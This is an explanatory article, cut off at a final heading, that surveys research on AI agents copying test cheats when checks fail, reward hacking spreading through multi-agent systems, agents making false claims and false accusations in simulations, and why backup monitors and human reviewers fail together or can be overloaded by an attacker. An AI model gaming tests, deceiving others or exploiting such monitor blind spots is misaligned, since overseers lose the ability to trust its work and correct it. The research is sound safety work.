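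Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were not allowed to change the tests or write special cases for them. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Honest agents either reported the faulty test or submitted a correct program that failed it, while cheating agents made it pass.

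Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. This check accepted cheats and rejected every correct program.

These results are all for GPT-5.6-luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
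|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Nothing, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier example to copy. Vaid traced this to the sentence explaining how acceptance worked.

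Vaid offers two explanations for the copying that followed. Agents may treat the label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows them a method that works, since a teammate's cheat is the only code in it that passes. Both probably contribute, because agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record labelled it rejected, but most still copied it.

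### A reviewer that rejects nearly every cheat

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic labels with verdicts from a language model that read the code. This reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, performing far better than most of the critics in earlier sections. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

It is hard to tell how many of the 59 agents cheated because of what they saw. Vaid gives no cheating rate for the same set-up with no cheat in view. In other experiments, the rate with an empty record ranged from zero to 44%, depending partly on whether the instructions contained the sentence about acceptance. The 34% may include many agents that would have cheated anyway.

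The experiment shows that a critic can do its job almost perfectly while the workers keep misbehaving. A critic removes only a share of the bad work it receives, so more gets through when the workers produce more. Suppose the refund system's workers propose 20 forbidden refunds in every 2,000, and the critic catches 95% of them. On average, one gets through. If the workers start proposing 200 in every 2,000 during an outage and continue afterward, an average of ten get through, even though the critic is as accurate as before.

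### After the check is repaired

The audit line in the table is the closest Vaid's experiments come to repairing a failed check. When agents were told that the acceptance had been reversed and the cheating teammate penalised, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment with the same model, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, so the correction undid very roughly half the effect of the original mistake.

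The effect also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Those agents were continuing the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Restarting the agents after a critic's outage may therefore be an easy and effective precaution, provided that the cheat isn't still in the files they read.

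Clearing each agent's memory may not stop misconduct from spreading if the agents keep influencing one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used a stubborn minority to push groups of agents towards opinions the agents did not favour individually. In at least one case, the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents had left, even though individual agents had no memory. Physicists call this persistence hysteresis. The experiment concerned stated opinions, and agents may be slower to follow a majority into forbidden actions.

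### When copied cheats multiply

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when cheating grows and when it dies out. They trained small open models until the models cheated, mostly by making the test software report failures as passes or quit early with a success signal. Other models then read their submissions as examples before solving different problems. In some experiments, the agents formed a chain, and each read only the passing work of the agent before it.

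On hard problems, cheating often continued after the original cheat had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it increased, and code comments justifying the trick became more common and more persuasive.

The mathematics is simple while cheats are rare. Let *x* be the share of cheats among the passing submissions. An agent that reads *k* of them sees a cheat with a probability of about *kx*. If it sees one, it cheats successfully with probability *θ*. An agent that sees none produces other passing work with probability *u*. The share of cheats in the next batch is then about *Rx*, where

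R = kθ / u

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Growth is more likely on hard problems because honest work rarely passes, which makes *u* small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.4, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.3, when the cheats came with justifying comments. Without the comments, the estimate was below 1.

When only work that a verifier accepts reaches the next agent, *R* is multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of cheats the verifier accepts and *b* is the share of other passing work it accepts. A verifier that accepts 10% of cheats and 90% of other passing work would lower *R* from 3.4 to about 0.4, so rare cheats would disappear. A verifier that has silently failed and accepts everything leaves *R* at 3.4.

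How long the verifier was broken also matters, because the formula holds only while cheats are rare. Suppose that every example in the shared files is a cheat when somebody repairs the verifier, and that an agent reading them produces a working cheat 90% of the time and an honest passing solution 5% of the time. If the repaired verifier accepts 10% of cheats and 90% of honest solutions, it accepts 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 cheats and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 honest solutions per attempt. Two-thirds of the first batch accepted after the repair would still be cheats.

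In this model, agents can't see work once it is rejected, whereas in Vaid's experiments rejected work stayed in the record with a label. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. The calculation gives a good reason to try deleting them, since an agent can't copy a cheat it never sees.

A faulty check can also lead a coordinator to give more work to an agent that cheats, even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinator assign tasks using each agent's past work and test results. Several of the models they tried as coordinators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model, because cheating had earned it a good record. After repairing a check, operators would also have to correct such scores, or the coordinator would keep preferring whichever agent exploited the fault best.

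### What slowed the spread

Vaid tested several ways to discourage copying, again mostly with GPT-5.6-luna:

| Measure | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Honest teammate's note in the record, cheat already accepted | 96% | 93% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two honest warnings in the chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

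Warnings that named the faulty test and restated the rule worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. A warning that arrives while the critic is deciding could therefore prevent far more cheating than one that arrives the next day. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, so that agents never see an approval that is later withdrawn.

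Warnings also helped in large networks. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. No entry carried a label. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

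Across these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating may have spread between neighbours, but Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random after the first round, so the difference could have other causes. For example, some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. The cheating also didn't last, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

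Hu and colleagues slowed the spread by adding correct solutions to the pool of examples. They calculated that cheating should stop growing once these made up about 53% of the candidates. In their test, cheating grew with no additions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. They also tried separate verifiers, which blocked most cheats but rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests, so a repaired critic should probably not see the verdicts from when it was broken.

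### Models that didn't copy

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (2026), software engineer Mawer responded to Vaid with a test closer to everyday programming. Mawer asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 200 times to fix a failing test that it could pass only by hard-coding the expected answer or changing the tests. In 80 runs, the code already contained a trick of this kind, with a comment saying that it had been approved. No agent copied or removed the trick.

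The first result agrees with Vaid's, because Mawer also used Claude models. Mawer worries more about the second. An agent asked to fix one test has good reason to leave approved code alone, but work wrongly accepted during an outage then stays in place until somebody is assigned to look for it.

Anthropic's models can also copy cheating. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its submissions after reading cheating examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. When GPT-5.5 could retry after failing, however, it cheated in up to 30% of those cases. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so a model that resists one kind of cheat may still copy another.

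Agents may be more likely to cause harm when they take over unfinished work than when they read finished examples. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took harmful actions in at most 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks they inherited with an unsafe plan already under way.

### Agents that police one another

If honest agents can warn their teammates, a group might be able to correct itself while its critic is down, but it may not try. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents passed exploits to one another on a message board, with no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop this. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they were unlikely to object.

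Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave agents a formal way to report one another. Their agents competed to sell products on social media, attract chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Half were well behaved. The rest were either trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, or instructed to win at any cost. At first, any report removed the accused agent. The badly trained agents used false reports to eliminate competitors, and in two of the three settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

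Their most consistent remedy gives each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + c(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that a verifier has confirmed, *f* is the number the verifier has rejected, and *c* sets the severity of the penalty. Every agent starts at 2/3. With *c* at 3, one rejected report lowers this to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. Agents that keep making false accusations soon lose their influence. This system was the best or second best of five in 11 of 12 tests.

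The reputation system still depends on a verifier, a small language model, and its formula implies that a verifier outage could do lasting damage. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects every report for a day, and an honest agent files two accurate ones. The agent's reputation falls to 1/6, and after the verifier recovers, the agent needs 18 confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. Operators would need to cancel the verdicts from the outage as well as restart the verifier.

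Experiments in which agents punish one another directly, without a verifier, are less encouraging. They mostly use games in which each player can contribute money to a common pool or keep it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that punishing others costs the punisher, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that agents contributed slightly less when they had the option to punish, and attributes the drop to the cost of the punishments. The agents also tended to punish the more generous players.

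Agents can also learn to punish others for not punishing cheats, according to a review of earlier work in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). But peer punishment can enforce a bad norm too. When researchers told the agents to be bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and the other agents punished anyone who objected.

### Five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI ran a much longer experiment with agents that had no outside supervisor. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and each run for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries, and could pass laws if 70% of voters agreed. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents still had tools for punching, stealing and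 burning down buildings.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the agents died | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| All four mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most active, but divided |

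The Claude town was less honest than its crime record suggests. Its agents made 18 verified false claims, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent pretended to have no credits left in order to get some from others. A monitor that watched only for forbidden tool use would have missed all of these claims.

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adapt to the behavior of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The evidence that agents pick up misconduct from others is much weaker. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude town, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's violations, while the third committed only three, so the model and the surroundings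 don't explain everything. Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents restrained one another, or because seven of the ten died.

The company ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern held, but it gives detailed figures for only one run of each. In *The World that deleted itself*, the blogger reamby objects that the designers' choices about resources and government shape what looks like spontaneous behaviour. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

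The experiment is of limited use for studying oversight failure, mainly because the towns differed only in their models. None of the five had a supervisor, so it can't show how much of the crime a supervisor would have prevented, and the Claude town had no crime to prevent. A useful comparison would run the Gemini town three times, once with a working monitor, once without one, and once with a monitor that fails on the fifth day and returns on the tenth. If crime after the tenth day stayed higher in the third run than in the first, the outage would have changed the agents' behaviour in a way that restoring the monitor didn't undo.

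## Backup monitors that fail together

A second monitor can catch harmful actions that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. The second monitor adds much less if the two tend to miss the same actions. Software engineers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether programs written by people fail together in this way. Most of the evidence, old and new, is about wrong answers rather than harm, though one recent study measured how often monitors approve fraudulent payments.

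### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. The expected benefit depends on the independence hypothesis, the assumption that one version's failure on an input doesn't make another version more likely to fail on it. If each version fails once in a thousand inputs, two independent versions fail together once in a million.

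By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways had a system that switched signals to red whenever its two programs disagreed. The railway's design fails closed if one program is wrong, but it can't detect an error that both programs make.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't filter out faults that several programs shared.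 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. To test independence, let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which program *i* failed. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program, exactly one program, or more than one program fails on a given input are

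P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the 27 programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than predicted. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

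In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them plus 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

Several students made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made errors that others had made.

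### What the critics disputed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected to the experiment. This account relies on Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes and answers the objections, so it comes from one side. The critics thought the task was too small, the testing too light and the student programmers' methods too casual, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before the programs passed acceptance testing.

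Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, made programs fail on the same input. They could find no published independence test from the UCLA experiment. They also argue that its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ.

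A later experiment is stronger evidence than either side's arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes this NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the study used methods close to those of the UCLA group and still rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

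Redundancy did help in both experiments. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one per million. Knight and Leveson argued against calculating the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, but they did not claim that the technique was useless.

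Independence is also very hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it at the reliability that life-critical software needs. The same problem affects good monitors. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action about once in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is that low, an operator would need about three million harmful test cases with no joint misses.

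### The beta-factor model

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, beginning with a reactor safety report in 1975. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate their effect. It splits a component's failure rate into a part due to shared causes and a part specific to that component. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature and improper maintenance among the typical shared causes.

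Suppose that each monitor misses a share *p* of harmful actions, that a fraction *b* of those misses comes from shared causes, and that either monitor can block an action. Both then miss a share of about

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers actions that both monitors miss because of a shared cause, and the second covers actions that both happen to miss for separate reasons. Adding more monitors changes only the exponent. The table shows the share of harmful actions that get past every monitor when each one misses 10%.

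| Number of monitors | Independent (b = 0) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.0% | 3.0% |

When *b* is 0.3, a second monitor is still well worth having because it cuts misses from 10% to about 3.5%. A third cuts them only to about 3.0%, and adding more can't bring them below 3%. Two monitors with *b* at 0.1 do better than ten with *b* at 0.3. Improving the monitors also helps more than adding a third. If two monitors with *b* at 0.3 each missed 5% instead of 10%, the share missed by both would be about 1.6%.

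Adding monitors also increases false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench (2026)*, a set of tests for language-model monitors, measures false alarms as well as misses, because a monitor that blocks too much harmless work isn't usable. If each monitor independently blocks 5% of harmless actions, two monitors together block nearly 10% and three block about 14%.

The same formula applies to crashes. Suppose the refund system's monitor and its backup are each down 2% of the time. If the outages are independent, both are down 0.04% of the time, or during about 400 of every million actions. If 30% of the outages have a shared cause, such as a failure at the cloud provider that runs both monitors, both are down about 0.62% of the time, or during about 6,200 of every million actions.

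An operator can estimate *b* by giving both monitors the same known harmful cases and counting the ones that both miss. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 cases, they would both miss about two if their failures were independent, while seven joint misses would suggest a *b* of roughly 0.3. Testing the monitors on different cases can't show how often they fail together.

For simplicity, the model assumes that a shared cause defeats all the monitors at once. In practice, two of three monitors may share a weakness that the third lacks. In that case, how much an added monitor helps depends heavily on which one the operator adds.

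### How often language models make the same mistakes

The beta factor for language models would be small if models from different companies made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the 71-model collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the 349-model collection, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

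More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In the smaller collection, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues estimate an increase of about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

A model that judges answers from its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

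Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on exam questions and found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after accounting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues argue from this trend that oversight will become riskier as people rely on it more and as models come to share more blind spots, but they didn't test monitors that watch agents.

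Neither study directly measures how often two monitors would miss the same action. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A monitor has only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about a case always agree. The relevant measure for monitors is how often both are wrong about the same case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth is

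effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence. This is a serious problem for operators who treat agreement between monitors as confirmation. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, and the nine were then equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

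People disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found much the same on a test with definite answers. The panel was equivalent to two independent votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are old models, but the studies of accuracy give little reason to expect newer ones to differ more from one another.

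If two monitors each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and their misses are as correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges (φ = 0.39), both would miss a share *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, that is about 4.5%, somewhat worse than in the example with *b* at 0.3. This is only a rough illustration, because the judges were doing a different task and were wrong about a third of the time.

### Shared models and copied verdicts

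Two papers from 2025 predicted such problems without measuring them. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that supervising models are built in much the same way as the agents they watch, so they can inherit the same biases. They also warn that supervisors that align with one another's judgments could fail together. Reid and colleagues treat these two problems as separate failure modes, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share a weakness, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

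Conformity and monoculture need different remedies. An operator can reduce conformity with almost no overhead by having each monitor reach a verdict before it receives the others' verdicts. This doesn't help with monoculture, because monitors can make the same mistakes without communicating, as Kohli's judges did.

Bisconti and colleagues recommend using different kinds of oversight signal, more than one way of observing the agents, and separate authority for different supervisors. They don't test any of these, but other studies provide some evidence on what makes monitors differ.

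### Monitors from different developers

Kohli's results suggest that buying the backup from another company, which is the easiest change, helps very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers. The judges in each of the three most closely correlated pairs came from different developers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial screening. On a million inputs, these programs had 429 joint failures, while 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle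 that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same coding tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. Writing the programs in different languages didn't remove the overlap either.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than all the others combined. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each, because at least two of their members had the same fault. Voting among monitors therefore hardly protects against a mistake that most of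 them make, although it protects well against one unusually bad monitor.

None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so any one of them would have been better than a vote among three programs chosen at random. Kohli's best judge likewise matched or beat the whole panel. An operator may do better to test candidate monitors on cases with known answers and choose the best one than to pay for several.

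### Monitors that read different evidence

Giving monitors different evidence has worked better than using models from different developers. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that decided whether a company should pay an invoice. Each of the twelve monitors used one of four small models from different developers and could read only one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the vendor, or the vendor's website.

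False information in one source could reliably mislead all four models that read it into approving a fraud, but none of the eight that read something else. Part of this result is built into the design, since those eight never received the false information. But the experiment shows that using models from four developers gave no dependable protection when all four read the same false evidence. Every monitor also read the paying agent's own explanation, and no wording Zanolini tried there could reliably persuade a monitor to approve a fraud.

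The operator should therefore count sources rather than votes. One false source can produce four wrong approvals, so a rule that only counts votes must require at least five approvals out of twelve to be safe. Zanolini's rule requires approvals from monitors that read at least two different sources. In the main test, it was as safe as the best vote-counting rule but blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

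Misleading text could also cause the opposite error, making the small models block correct payments. This affected models across all three sources, because they all read the agent's explanation. Three of the strongest commercial models ignored such text in all but one case. In this experiment, varied evidence protected safety, but models also had to resist misleading text to protect liveness, the property that correct payments go through.

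Zanolini gives a condition for keeping both safety and liveness. No approval rule can guarantee both if an attack could fool one set of monitors into approving a bad payment, an attack could fool another set into blocking a good one, and the two sets together include every monitor. Suppose, for example, that three monitors read one source each. If an attack can make two of them block a good payment, that payment arrives with only one approval. A fraudulent payment backed by one false source can arrive with one approval from the same monitor, so no rule can accept the good payment and reject the fraudulent one.

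This happened in the main test, where under one attack the only monitors that approved came from a single source. That result contradicted Zanolini's preregistered prediction. Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compares the payment with the vendor record, solved the problem for every attack measured.

The payments were invented, and the monitors checked only whether each payment matched the request and the records. A payment that matches both but should never have been requested would pass. The sources also have to be separate. If the vendor's website and the company's record both take account numbers from one database, a single false entry would appear in both.

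Backup monitors can fail together because they all lack the same evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied leaks in which one customer's data influences what another customer receives. A record of one run can't always reveal such a leak, because the only sign may be that the output changes when the first customer's data changes. Asking monitors to imagine a second run left their accuracy at 50.4%, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose to 90.0% when they received the results of a real second run and a rule for comparing the two. Adding more monitors that read the same single record would not supply the missing information.

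### Fixed rules and people

A fixed program can't be persuaded, and it doesn't share a language model's reasoning habits. In another of Xu's tests, the leaks were clear enough to detect every time, yet nine language-model monitors averaged 60.9% accuracy, while a 20-line code check scored 100%. Xu also had two leading models review an early version of the benchmark. Both approved it, but a simple statistical test then found a bias that invalidated three of the study's findings.

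Rules can also fail, but in different ways. When outputs vary for harmless reasons, someone has to decide which differences count as leaks. Xu found that a narrow comparison missed 98.6% of leaks outside the part of the output it examined, while a broad one flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic. The fixed checks in MAS-Guard, which mostly covered message routes and formats, added almost no protection. A rule is a good backup if it checks for the specific error that could occur, such as an account number that doesn't match the vendor's record.

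There is limited evidence that people make different mistakes from language models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence questions, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate for people is probably too high, for two reasons. Kohli drew their votes at random from the pooled answers to each question, which removes any tendency of particular people to err alike. The correct answers were also defined as the majority view of those same people.

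As the 27 students showed, people who work separately can still share misconceptions. A human reviewer who reads the same forged invoice as the monitor may be fooled by it too, and one who reads only the monitor's summary can't see what it left out. An operator most needs to know how often a person and a model miss the same harmful action. Kohli didn't measure that, and leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would be more independent.

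## Overloaded reviewers and monitoring inside an AI company

In many deployed systems, the last check is a person. For example, a coding agent waits for its user to click "approve" before it deletes a folder. A company that runs many agents can't have someone approve every step, so software reads the agents' records and passes a few suspicious ones to staff. Researchers who study these arrangements mostly count dangerous or forbidden actions, which measures safety more directly than task accuracy does. But much of their evidence comes from simulations, and much of the rest from the companies themselves.

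### A reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled an approval gate for a coding agent. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised command that deletes files. Turan was the only labeller, and marked 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

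To find out whether other reviewers would agree, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles, measured by kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for chance with the same formula that Goel and colleagues used for the similarity of two models. It is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.52 means two reviewers agree about 71% of the time. The model labelled 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role, but only 45 in the cautious one. No people took part, so this is at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers differ.

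Turan then assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake: 1 for a needless review, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. Allowing everything would give an average penalty of 14.5 per action, while sending everything for review would give 0.6, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to the person. This assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

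A second model drops that assumption. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 actions. Its catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

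| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises at first as the guard sends more actions for review, because fewer dangerous ones bypass the reviewer. It then falls because, once the reviewer is past capacity, each needless review lowers the chance of catching any given later dangerous action by up to two percentage points. If 20 dangerous actions are still in the queue, one needless review can let up to 0.4 more of them through on average.

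Turan assumed the shape of this curve and knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. The fall in safety follows directly from that assumption. The model also has no rest breaks and only one reviewer. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each, who took 25 actions each, would catch every dangerous action in the model, and sending everything for review would again be the safest policy. Turan claims only that safety should peak somewhere below full review, not that the percentages are realistic.

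The model shows why a team of agents could be harder to supervise than a single agent. If five agents each send the same person 13 actions a day, that person reviews 65, enough to reach the bottom of the curve. A tired reviewer who approves everything is also a silent fault, and even a fail-closed gate does not protect against it.

An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose, much as intruders can set off so many security alarms that analysts overlook the important one. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 before the reviewer began to miss anything. This result depends on the guard always sending the malicious action for review. A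 guard with a higher threshold sends fewer harmless actions to the reviewer, but it is also more likely to let the malicious one through without review.

### How people review

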